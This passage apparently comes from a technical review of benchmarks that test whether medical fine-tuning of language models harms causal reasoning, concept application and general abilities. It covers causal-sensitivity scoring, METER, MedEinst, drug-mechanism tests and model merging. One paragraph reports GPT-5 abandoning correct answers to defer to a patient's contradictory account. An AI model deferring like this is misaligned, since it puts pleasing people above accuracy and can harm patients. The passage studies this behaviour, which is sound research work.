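- 0.5 if it has dropped only some of them, or has only expressed doubt in its explanation
- 0 if it still recommends the same HER2-targeted drugs

A model that now recommends chemotherapy alone scores 1, and one that drops pertuzumab but keeps trastuzumab scores 0.5. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average of these scores over all the altered cases.

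Turk compared this with an existing measure, the Consensus Match Score, which mostly reflects how many of the panel's treatments the model recommends:

0.6 × (share of strongly agreed treatments recommended) + 0.2 × (share of tacitly agreed treatments recommended) + 0.15 × (1 − rate of recommending rejected treatments) + 0.05 × (plausibility of any other recommendations)

The Consensus Match Score uses only the original record, so a model can score well by always recommending the usual drugs for a given cancer. The table shows this score and the Causal Sensitivity Score for six general models, then breaks down the Causal Sensitivity Score by the four main kinds of change.

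| Model | Consensus Match | Causal Sensitivity | Tumour marker changed | Earlier treatment failed | Tumour marker removed | Surgery changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.504 | 0.779 | 0.406 | 0.082 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.523 | 0.770 | 0.316 | 0.119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.415 | 0.766 | 0.269 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.326 | 0.582 | 0.394 | 0.039 |
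| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.294 | 0.142 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.496 | 0.868 | 0.225 | 0.172 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 covered the panel's treatments equally well, but GPT-5.4 responded much less to changes in the patient. Grok ranked last on coverage and first on sensitivity to those changes. A good coverage score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is responding to the patient. The two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.49), but six models are too few to show a trade-off between the two abilities. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur 36% of the time.

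Turk wrote the rules alone, and no oncologist had yet reviewed them. The HER2 rule could penalize good advice, because it requires the model to drop trastuzumab deruxtecan, which doctors also use for some breast cancers that count as HER2-negative but carry a little of the protein.

### Why every model failed on surgery

The lowest scores came from changes to a patient's surgical history, where the best model scored 0.172. One rule deletes the record of the operation that removed the tumour. Drugs given after such an operation to kill any remaining cancer cells are called adjuvant treatment. If the tumour is still there, the patient needs treatment for the tumour itself, so the model should stop describing its plan as adjuvant.

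The test may have caused some of these failures. Three medical professionals checked 100 of the altered cases. Of the 49 that involved surgery, 29 were each judged medically incoherent by at least one reviewer. For example, a rule might add an operation meant to cure the patient to the record of someone whose cancer had already spread. Deleting an operation could also leave phrases such as "post-op" elsewhere in the record. In either situation, a model might sensibly keep its original advice and would then score zero.

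Removing the incoherent cases did not raise the scores, however. The human raters' scores on the remaining 20 surgery cases averaged 0.10. This makes a real weakness more likely, but 20 answers across six models is very little evidence, and Turk had not yet counted the records that still mentioned the operation elsewhere.

A further experiment suggests that some models had trouble finding or using the change in such a long record. Turk let the models look up one section at a time instead of reading everything at once. On 100 surgery changes, five of the six models improved their scores by 2.5 to 20.3 points, and the best reached 0.273. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050, although it looked up the procedures section about as often as the others. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including the prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Still, anyone who uses this test on a clinical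 derivative should check that the model can find the altered fact before concluding that it can't reason about that fact.

Turk tested no clinical derivatives, so the scores don't show what clinical training does. But even the closely related GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini differ by 13 points in overall score, which is another reason to compare a derivative with the exact model it was trained from.

### Questions at each level of the causal ladder

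Another approach is to ask causal questions directly. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,145 short passages of general text, each with three multiple-choice questions, one for each level of the causal ladder. Since all three questions use the same passage, a lower score at a higher level can't be due to a harder text.

In one illustration, a clot in a patient's coronary artery cuts off the blood supply, and part of his heart muscle dies during the four hours before anyone treats him. The lowest-level question is what caused the loss of blood supply, and the answer is in the passage. The intervention question is what would happen if doctors reopened the artery. The counterfactual question is whether less muscle would have died if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening.

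At the lowest level here, the model has to identify a cause that the text states or implies. This is close to reading comprehension and not quite Pearl's association. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
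| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |

People did only slightly worse on the harder questions, while every model's score dropped sharply. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. The difference between the two Qwen models probably matters more for clinical training, because many models adapted for clinical use have only 4 to 8 billion parameters. The two were equally good at finding a stated cause, but the smaller one was 18 points behind on both of the higher levels. Testing only whether a model can find a stated cause could therefore miss a large loss in its ability to reason about treatments and alternatives.

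The kinds of mistake also changed with the type of question. On questions about finding a cause, Gemini 3 Flash's most common error was choosing a true but irrelevant fact (46% of errors). On counterfactual questions, half of its errors were statements that the passage did not support. Li and colleagues had removed causes and effects that models could connect without reading the passage, so general knowledge was little help. A clinical model trained to recall medical facts might be especially likely to rely on what usually happens instead of what is in the patient's record. Researchers could use METER to test this, but Li and colleagues did not include any clinical models.

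The pattern is less clear in medicine. For *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues (2025) wrote 99 questions about eight common blood tests, 33 at each level, and gave them to OpenAI's o1 and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One set concerns a 61-year-old woman who smokes and has an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, of 8.2. The models had to predict how her HbA1c would change if she quit, and whether it would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked. Four medically trained raters judged each answer.

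Across both models, a majority of raters accepted 45 of 66 answers about association, 60 of 66 about interventions and 54 of 66 about counterfactuals. The models did worst on association, which should be the easiest level. The team calculated the study's headline scores by comparing each rater with the majority, so those scores partly measure how well the raters agreed and are harder to interpret than the counts of accepted answers.

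A likely explanation is that a question can be worded as an intervention and still require only recall. Textbooks and health websites often mention the benefits of giving up smoking, so a model can recall that quitting is good without working through its effects. All four raters gave the Llama model top marks for answering that a 63-year-old man's HbA1c would fall within four months of quitting. But people often gain weight when they stop smoking, which can raise blood sugar. A model that reasoned about the causes would probably have mentioned this.

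Checking the model's answers against each other would have made the test stricter. The o1 model answered that smoking has no direct, immediate effect on LDL cholesterol, and also that a patient would probably have lower LDL if he had never smoked. Every rater accepted both answers. The answers are compatible if the effect takes years to build up, but the raters judged each one separately, so the test couldn't show whether the model's answers formed a single consistent account.

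For *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 write 60 yes-or-no scenarios about people taking HIV drugs with other medicines, 20 for each level. Seven general models then answered every question five times, and the team measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The larger models mostly repeated their own answers, with agreement between 0.62 and 0.96. Their agreement with the answers supplied with the scenarios was much lower, between 0.15 and 0.41, and fell from association to counterfactual. Six experts rated the scenarios and explanations 3.42 out of 5 on average. The ratings hardly varied by level (3.55 for association, 3.34 for intervention and 3.37 for counterfactual), but the experts agreed with each other less at higher levels.

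The answer key was part of the problem. In one scenario, a 30-year-old with HIV and a history of muscle disease takes bictegravir, and the question is whether starting atorvastatin would raise the risk of muscle damage. The model that wrote the scenario answered no because the two drugs don't interact, but atorvastatin, like other statins, can damage muscle by itself. Given a simpler prompt, the seven models answered yes 47 times out of 50.

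The counterfactual version is harder to score. The patient has now developed muscle damage after starting atorvastatin, and the question is whether he would have avoided it without the drug. The key's answer was again "no", and 43 of the 50 answers were "yes". Neither is justified, because the answer depends on how likely the drug is to have caused this patient's symptoms, as with the woman on the statin, and the scenario doesn't describe his earlier muscle disease well enough to judge. The other seven answers were "uncertain", which is probably the best response. This example illustrates why Prosperi and colleagues warn that their results measure consistency and not correctness.

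Neither medical study tested a clinical version of a general model. Bhasuran and colleagues left out medical models because companies that sell hospital record systems still rely mainly on general ones.

### Judging whether a drug caused a reaction

The best case for medical training comes from drug safety. When someone reports a harm after taking a drug, assessors judge how likely it is that the drug caused the harm. This is close to the counterfactual question of whether the patient would have been harmed without the drug.

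Many assessors use the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions worth between −1 and +2 points each. They rate the drug a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, a probable one at 5 to 8, a possible one at 1 to 4, and a doubtful one at 0 or less. Suppose the woman's pain eased after she stopped her statin. Her case scores one point because earlier reports link statins to muscle pain, two because the pain began after she took the drug, and one because it improved when she stopped. If nothing else could explain the pain, it scores two more, for a total of 6, and the statin is a "probable" cause. If she has an underactive thyroid, which could also explain the pain, it loses a point instead, and the total of 3 means the statin is only a "possible" cause.

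*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) compared three biomedical models with two human experts on 150 reports. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model, chose the same final category as the experts in up to 64% of cases when it used the Naranjo scale. Heckmann and colleagues contrast this with 34% for general models in an earlier study, and conclude that biomedical training is a necessary step towards reliable automated assessment.

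That conclusion goes too far, because the two figures come from different tests. In the earlier study, *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*, Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Only 10 of the 150 reports in the new study were of that kind. Abate and colleagues also used a World Health Organization (WHO) method instead of the Naranjo scale. When the best biomedical model used a WHO method, its agreement with the experts fell to 23.3%, below the 34% for general models.

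Even the 34% figure is uncertain, because Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, describe the same earlier study as finding 71% agreement for ChatGPT and 53% for Gemini. The two papers may be using different measures of agreement, but neither paper's figures can serve as a simple baseline for general models.

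In their own test, Ha and colleagues gave 337 pairs of a drug and a reaction to four general models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series and two from Google's Gemini 2.5 series. The models matched the experts' category for 58% to 80% of the pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. Comparing these scores with the biomedical model's 23.3% would be just as poor a comparison, even though it seems to reverse the result. Ha and colleagues had organised the reports into summaries, used much larger models, and applied a WHO method with different categories.

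In both studies, one answer was also much more common than the others, which inflates raw agreement with the experts. Experts classed 61% of Ha and colleagues' pairs as "unlikely", so a program that always gave that answer would score 61%. Their best model identified only 28% of the "possible" pairs, where the evidence is mixed and judgement matters most. In the biomedical study, most reports fell into the "possible" category. TinyLlama, a model with only 1.1 billion parameters that often departed from its instructions, still agreed with the experts in 56.7% of cases.

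The best biomedical model's agreement with the experts varied across the individual Naranjo questions. It was over 80% on items such as whether a placebo had produced the same reaction, but few reports of this kind contain such information, so the answer is usually the same. Agreement was only 53% to 64% on the questions about timing, objective evidence and alternative causes, the last of which would distinguish the statin from the thyroid as the cause.

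None of these studies tested the general models that the biomedical ones came from, so the 64% could be higher or lower than the parent model's score on the same reports.

### One clinical model compared with its parent

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same causal test to a clinical model and the general model it was built from. Of the studies described here, only *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) does this. The eight models it tested include only one clear pair: Microsoft's general model Phi-4 and Meditron3-Phi4-14B, a version of Phi-4 fine-tuned on medical text.

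The team took 1,001 notes on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital and removed everything that happened after admission. They then changed one detail at a time, either the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, or one of six vital signs, such as heart rate or temperature. This produced almost 167,000 altered notes. The models had to predict whether the patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care. Each note was presented both as full text and as a short template with only the details under study.

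The team sorted vital-sign values into bands from very low to very high. If a heart rate rose from 89 to 120 beats per minute, for example, it left the normal band, so the predicted risk of death and length of stay should both have increased. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the prediction moved in the expected direction.

| Prediction | Form of the note | Phi-4 (parent) | Meditron3 (derivative) |
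|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Full text | 73.1 | 69.8 |
| Death | Template | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| Length of stay | Full text | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| Length of stay | Template | 89.5 | 91.2 |

The clinical model did slightly worse than its parent on full notes and slightly better on templates, with differences of at most 3.3 points. The team gives no margin of error for these figures, and all the altered notes come from the same 1,001 patients, so differences this small could be due to chance. The result is evidence against a large drop in performance on this task, at least for this model.

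Meditron3 changed its predictions much less than Phi-4 did. On templates, the average shift in its predicted probabilities of death, measured by KL divergence, was 0.22, compared with 1.37 for Phi-4. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that medical models are more conservative. Smaller shifts could be good or bad, since the test specifies which way a prediction should move but not how far. Phi-4 was also one of the two models whose predictions shifted most when the patient's ethnicity or sex changed, and smaller shifts in response to those details may be an improvement.

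The other medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, looks worse. Its predictions of death moved in the right direction for only 54.8% of changes to full notes, the lowest rate of the eight models, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 69.5%. OpenBioLLM also scored 6 to 8 percentage points below Llama 3.3 in the other three conditions. The study lists Llama 3.3 as OpenBioLLM's parent, but OpenBioLLM was built on the older Llama 3, so the gap may include Meta's improvements between the two versions as well as any harm from medical training.

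The medical models as a group were not consistently better or worse than the general ones. On templates, Meditron3 had the highest rate of all eight models for both predictions, while OpenBioLLM tied for last in predicting deaths.

A more basic limitation is that this test measures only association, the lowest level of the causal ladder. Patients with a fast heart rate, which can be a sign of infection or blood loss, die more often. A model can use that association to move its prediction in the right direction without working out that slowing the heart with a drug might leave the infection or bleeding untreated. The scoring can also penalise good clinical judgement. It treats a systolic blood pressure of 125 as high and one of 95 as normal, although many doctors would find 125 more reassuring in a critically ill patient.

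The one clear comparison between a clinical model and its parent thus included no questions about interventions or counterfactuals, where weaker reasoning would be most likely to appear. It does not settle whether clinical alignment weakens causal and conceptual reasoning, and the evidence from the other studies is too indirect to do so.

A developer who has both models could run the missing test with fairly few resources. The developer would give each altered case to both the parent and the derivative, with questions at all three levels and a prompt suited to each model. Some changes, such as a new home address, should not affect the correct answer, because otherwise a model could do well by revising its advice after every edit. If the developer also trains on counterfactual patients, the test has to use different ones.

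Comparing the parent model with its derivative depends on the cases that only one of them gets right. Suppose that, out of 200 cases, both models are right on 100, both are wrong on 55, only the parent is right on 30, and only the derivative is right on 15. The parent scores 65% and the derivative 57.5%. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would happen about 4% of the time, so this would be reasonable evidence that the derivative has lost some ability. With a quarter as many cases and the same proportions, the split would be roughly 8 to 4, which could easily be chance.

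## Testing whether a model applies medical concepts to unfamiliar cases

A model can state a medical concept correctly and still fail to apply it to a case. A tester can separate the two abilities by writing a pair of questions about the same concept. The first, a knowledge probe, checks whether the model accepts the fact or rule. The second describes a case in which the model has to apply it without a reminder. Suppose a man with selective IgA deficiency reacted to his first blood transfusion. The probe might ask whether antibodies against IgA can cause such a reaction. The case question would ask how to prepare blood for his next transfusion, and the correct answer is to wash the cells.

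Suppose a developer gives both the probe and the case to a parent model and its clinical derivative. If the derivative does worse on both, it may just have lost the fact. If it still passes the probe but fails the case more often than the parent, it has become worse at applying the fact.

Ordinary exam scores can't show whether a model has improved at reasoning or only at recall. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort the questions in 11 medical and scientific benchmarks. It labeled only 32.8% as depending heavily on reasoning, so a model could gain several points from better recall alone.

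### Pairing each case with the knowledge it needs

In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) built a benchmark that pairs each reasoning item with probes, which are true-or-false statements about the knowledge behind it. Each item has a premise, written like an extract from a trial report or patient record, and a statement. The model has to decide whether the premise entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Six general models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each item ten times with step-by-step reasoning and ten times without.

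The benchmark covers four kinds of reasoning, with ten items for each. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across all models and prompts.

| Kind of reasoning | What the model has to do | Knowledge probes | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Distinguish an observed result from proof that a treatment caused it | 93 | 46 |
| Compositional grounding | Judge a drug, its dose and the patient's condition together | 96 | 5 |
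| Epistemic verification | Check a clinician's stated diagnosis against the evidence | 93 | 24 |
| Risk state abstraction | Consider how serious a harm is as well as how common | 86 | 9 |

Jullien and colleagues report overall averages of 91.8% for the probes and 25% for the cases, but their detailed results for the cases average about 21%.

One causal item concerns silver sulfadiazine, a cream for wounds. Of 20 wounds treated with it, 8 had healed fully by day 14. The statement is that the cream speeds up healing within two weeks. The effect of the cream is

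E[healing | do(cream)] − E[healing | do(no cream)]

where E means the average result. The study estimates the first term at 40% but gives no information about the second, because every wound received the cream. If 4 of 20 similar wounds would have healed without it, the cream helped. If 8 would have healed anyway, it did nothing, and if 12 would have, it slowed healing down. The statement is therefore neither proved nor disproved.

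Some of the models' answers gave this reason. Others took the 40% as evidence of faster healing, and a few models chose "neutral" only because 40% seemed too low to matter. Yet the models almost always agreed with the probe's statement that the result proves nothing without a comparison group.

Part of this gap comes from the format. A model that guesses gets half of the true-or-false probes right but only a third of the cases. The probe also states the principle that the model has to think of unaided in the case. That ability is still useful to measure, since a doctor who asks about a study will not usually point out its flaw first.

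A bigger problem is that the template for the causal items gives "contradiction" as the correct label, but the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as correct. Jullien and colleagues' definitions support "neutral", because a study without a comparison group doesn't show that a treatment fails. If they scored by the template, they marked some good answers wrong.

A similar doubt applies to an item about a woman with severe kidney disease who takes a high dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The statement lists the drug's expected benefits. The answer in the key is "contradiction" because the dose is dangerous for her, but a dangerous dose can still lower her blood sugar.

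Scores of 5% and 9% are so far below guessing that the models must have consistently chosen a different answer from the key. Some of those answers were clearly wrong. For a trial in which 20 of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and 3 had heart attacks, one model accepted that the pain was the greatest risk because it was the most common.

Jullien and colleagues tested no medical models, and their ten items of each kind are too few to detect a modest change. The design is still worth copying with more cases and an answer key that clinicians have checked. A tester comparing a parent model with its derivative should use the cases where both pass the probe, so that a difference in knowledge isn't mistaken for a difference in reasoning.

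### Cases in which one finding changes the diagnosis

Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks a better one. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this effect with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. As in the tests of causal response, the two cases in a pair are almost identical, but here the altered finding changes the correct diagnosis.

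In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain and trouble breathing, and a relative has had a collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. The family history still suggests a collapsed lung.

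The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate:

Bias Trap Rate = (pairs where the model gets the control case right and repeats that diagnosis for the trap case) ÷ (pairs where it gets the control case right)

GPT-5, for example, got about 2,923 of the control cases right. In the matching trap cases, it repeated the old diagnosis about 1,516 times (51.9%), switched to the correct diagnosis about 849 times, and gave some other wrong answer about 558 times.

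The table shows some of the general models, then all five medical models. The last column, calculated from Chen and colleagues' results, is the percentage of trap cases a model got right after solving the control.

| Model | Control cases right | Bias Trap Rate | Trap right after control right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 60.9 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 29 |
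| Qwen3 32B | 40.3 | 43.5 | 29 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 40.9 | 53.9 | 29 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 45.0 | 66.1 | 16 |
| Lingshu 32B (medical) | 27.7 | 54.2 | 22 |
| Lingshu 7B (medical) | 14.9 | 36.7 | 21 |
| Llama3-Med42 8B (medical) | 6.5 | 44.0 | 18 |

The Bias Trap Rate ranged from 43.0% to 60.9% across the ten general models, with an average of 48%. Across the five medical models, it ranged from 36.7% to 66.1%, with an average of 51%. The models within each group differ much more than the two group averages do.

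A low rate can also be misleading. Lingshu 7B had the lowest rate of any single model, but mainly because it often gave a third, incorrect diagnosis. It was no better than most models at finding the correct diagnosis. On the measure in the last column, the medical models did somewhat worse on average (21% against 27%), though MedGemma matched GPT-5.

Chen and colleagues did not test the models that the medical models were built from, so the difference could come from model size or from those original models. Each model's rate also covers a different set of pairs, with only about 350 for Llama3-Med42. A comparison between a medical model and its original should use the pairs for which both solve the control.

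Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%, so flawed cases are unlikely to explain rates this high. In more than 35% of the GPT-5 errors that the team analysed, the model's written reasoning omitted the finding that should have changed its answer.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, ECR-Agent, has a model list the patient's findings separately from its first guesses, look up evidence that would distinguish the candidate diseases, and downgrade any diagnosis whose expected signs are missing. With Qwen3 32B as the underlying model and stored lessons from 853 training cases, the method cut the Bias Trap Rate from 43.5% to 33.8%.

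### Reasoning from a drug's mechanism

*How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (Mohan and Karaletsos, 2025) tests recall and reasoning on the same drug mechanisms. A mechanism is the chain of effects through which a drug acts on a disease. For example, a statin blocks an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol, so liver cells make more of the receptors that remove LDL cholesterol from the blood.

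To test recall, the researchers asked GPT-4o how the drug treats the disease in 2,000 drug-disease pairs. The drug was a known treatment in 1,000 pairs and didn't treat the disease in the other 1,000. GPT-4o correctly gave a mechanism, or correctly found none, for 92% to 94% of the pairs.

The reasoning test added, removed or reversed one link in a causal chain and asked what would follow. The questions presented each change as something doctors had observed in unusual patients. Some changes affected the drug's first step, as if the statin no longer blocked the enzyme. Others came later in the chain, as if the statin still blocked the enzyme but the liver no longer put out more receptors. As a control, some questions described a change that should make no difference.

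The models answered once with the normal mechanism included in the prompt and once from memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Mechanism supplied | From memory | From memory, first step changed | From memory, deeper step changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 | 60 | 76 | 45 |
| o3 | 95 | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| o3-mini | 92 | 63 | 76 | 51 |
| o4-mini | 97 | 76 | 89 | 64 |
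| Qwen3 4B | 94 | 77 | 88 | 66 |

The models could reason about an altered mechanism when they were given it. They had much more trouble when they had to recall it first, even though GPT-4o could state most mechanisms when asked. Qwen3 4B, with only 4 billion parameters, did as well as any of OpenAI's models, which is encouraging for developers of small clinical models.

Some errors were simple failures of logic. The antibiotic ceftriaxone works by suppressing a protein that bacteria need. In a question where the drug instead made this protein more active, o4-mini suggested that a higher dose might be necessary, although that would make things worse.

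Other apparent errors were defensible. According to the answer key, removing a deep link stops the drug from working, but some drugs act on a disease by more than one route. When Mohan and Karaletsos also accepted "partially blocked" as an answer, o3's score on these cases rose from 15% to 85%. They checked some of the answers and concluded that the true figure lies between the strict and relaxed scores.

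The study tested only general models, but its two conditions, answering from memory and answering with the mechanism supplied, would suit a comparison between a parent model and its medically trained derivative. Medical training should raise the score from memory. If the score with the mechanism supplied fell, forgotten facts would be an unlikely explanation, and the developer would have good evidence of weaker reasoning.

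### Questions where the familiar answer is impossible

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 multiple-choice questions that use familiar medical language but rule out the familiar answer. In one, a lethargic patient is taking a blood thinner, which would normally raise concern about bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. GPT-4o still suspected a brain bleed because of an abnormal recording of brain activity.

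Other questions give a test result near the usual treatment threshold and a reason that threshold doesn't apply. About half include the option of seeking more information, which is sometimes the best choice. The questions require only basic clinical knowledge, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from inflexible reasoning than from missing knowledge.

Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. These models are about two years old, and newer ones may do much better. The questions are also deliberately odd, and most of the physicians got 20 of them wrong.

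The medical models Medalpaca and two sizes of Meditron3 scored close to zero. This is worse than random guessing, so the scores probably don't measure medical reasoning. Kim and colleagues attribute them to tangential answers, which some medical models also gave in Jeong and colleagues' study.

### Whether medical models do worse

General models fail all of these tests to some degree, so clinical training cannot be the only cause. Training on ordinary text already favours common patterns, and the preference training that makes a chatbot agreeable may add to the problem. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), GPT-5 abandoned nine correct answers when the patient's account contradicted the objective data. In five of those cases, three other leading models kept the right answer. The paper suggests that preference training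 taught GPT-5 to defer to what people tell it, but doesn't test this explanation. A clinical model built from a general one could inherit such a fault.

Medical models sometimes do better. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would make a different answer correct. For a question about a heparin dose, MedGemma 27B doubled the patient's weight, which doubled the dose. It produced a valid change for 63.3% of the 150 cases, while the other five models averaged 18%. However, language models judged all the changes, and the study did not include the model MedGemma was trained from.

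Thapa and colleagues compared medical models with the model they were built from, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned it separately on three sets of medical questions with worked reasoning, MedReason, medical-o1 and m23k. To test how well each model recovered from a mistake, they also started its answer with a wrong guess and an invitation to think again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

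| Model | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | All questions | All, after a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 48.4 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 29.3 |
| Parent, told to reason step by step | 56.9 | 40.7 | 51.6 | Not reported |
| Trained on MedReason | 54.9 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 24.4 |
| Trained on medical-o1 | 56.6 | 42.1 | 51.9 | 32.6 |
| Trained on m23k | 60.5 | 47.1 | 56.1 | 45.3 |

All three reasoning scores rose, whereas they should have fallen if clinical training improved recall at the expense of reasoning. The gap between recall and reasoning questions stayed at 12 to 15 points. But much of the improvement came from reasoning step by step, which the parent model could also do when told to. Only m23k gave a clear gain beyond what step-by-step reasoning provided.

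The wrong guess had more varied effects. The model trained on MedReason did worse than its parent, while the one trained on m23k did 16 points better. Clinical fine-tuning can therefore make a model less or more flexible, depending on the training material. Most of the questions were medical, so the result doesn't show how fine-tuning affected reasoning in other fields.

Overall, the medical models in these studies apply concepts about as well as general ones, though individual models differ widely. The strongest evidence comes from comparing medical models with the exact models they were adapted from, which shows no general loss on medical reasoning questions.

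How long a model reasons before it answers can hide or exaggerate a loss of ability. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a misleading opinion from a clinician lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Tests should therefore give the parent model and its derivative the same reasoning setting.

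The form of the question also affects the results. On the French exam questions in *MediQAl* (2025), models built to reason at length scored about 2 points lower on multiple-choice questions that required reasoning than on the other multiple-choice questions. The gap was more than 7 points on open-ended questions, so a test with only multiple-choice questions may understate the models' difficulty with reasoning.

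### General tests to run before and after clinical training

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful test design from outside medicine. It takes 11 kinds of task, such as arithmetic, programming and chess, and changes a rule in each while keeping the method of solution the same. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. A simpler question, such as which number follows 48 in base 9 (it is 50), checks that the model has understood the new rule. GPT-4 and the other models tested did consistently worse under the changed rules.

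A developer could reasonably run these tests on both the parent and the derivative:

- MMLU Pro can reveal a broad loss, as it did for MedGemma, but not whether recall or reasoning declined.
- METER tests causal reasoning about a passage that supplies the facts, so a lower score is more likely to reflect weaker reasoning. It misses whether a model can think of the relevant concept by itself.
- The arithmetic and programming tasks from Wu and colleagues, in their normal and altered forms, show whether a skill survives a change of rules. They involve no uncertainty and little causal reasoning, and newer models may have seen them in training.
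- Wu and colleagues' logic problems with false premises show whether a model follows what it has read or falls back on what it believes. Given that all birds are mammals and that a robin is a bird, it should conclude that a robin is a mammal. A model can do this well and still confuse association with causation.
- The drug-mechanism questions, with the mechanism supplied, test reasoning about interventions on medical material. They leave out everything that makes real patients difficult, such as missing records and several illnesses at once.

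If there is time for only two tests, METER and the drug-mechanism questions are probably the best choice. Both supply the facts, but METER is general and the drug-mechanism questions are medical. A clinical model that scores lower than its parent only on METER has probably lost some ability outside its specialty. If it scores lower on both, the developer has a reason to change the training before release, even if the MedQA score has gone up.

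## Continuing training on medical text without losing general abilities

Continued pretraining uses the same procedure that produced the parent model, but with medical text. The training software gives the model a passage, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it predicted the passage:

L = −Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

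Suppose a guideline warns against metformin "in severe renal impairment", and the model gives "renal" a probability of 0.2. That token adds 1.61 to the loss. With a probability of 0.8, it would add 0.22. The software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of passages.

The model learns medical facts from continued training on medical text, because knowing a fact makes the next word easier to predict. But the loss depends only on the medical passages. If a change to the weights helps the model predict "renal" but makes it worse at long division, the loss still falls and nothing in the training reverses the change.

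Training on millions of guidelines and web pages may also make an instruct model follow instructions less reliably, even if it loses no knowledge. Instruct models are trained to treat their input as a request and answer it, but these documents contain few requests.

Developers have two main ways to limit the loss of general abilities. They can mix general text into the training data, which is called replay, or merge the trained model with the original afterwards.

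### Eight models trained on German medical text

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, a November 2026 study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, tested the first method on eight instruct models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The team trained each model for one pass over 7.3 million German medical documents from the web (9.5 billion tokens). Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 31 hours on eight H100 processors. The team saved 18 checkpoints (copies of the model during training) per run and merged each one with the original model.

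The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. The Fraunhofer team used spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP:

θ(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_parent + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_trained

θ_parent and θ_trained are the same block of weights in the two models, each treated as a vector. Ω is the angle between the vectors, and t sets the position between the parent (t = 0) and the trained model (t = 1). Plain averaging can produce a vector shorter than either original. For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, the average has a length of 0.71, while SLERP keeps the length at 1. When the angle is small, the two methods give almost the same result.

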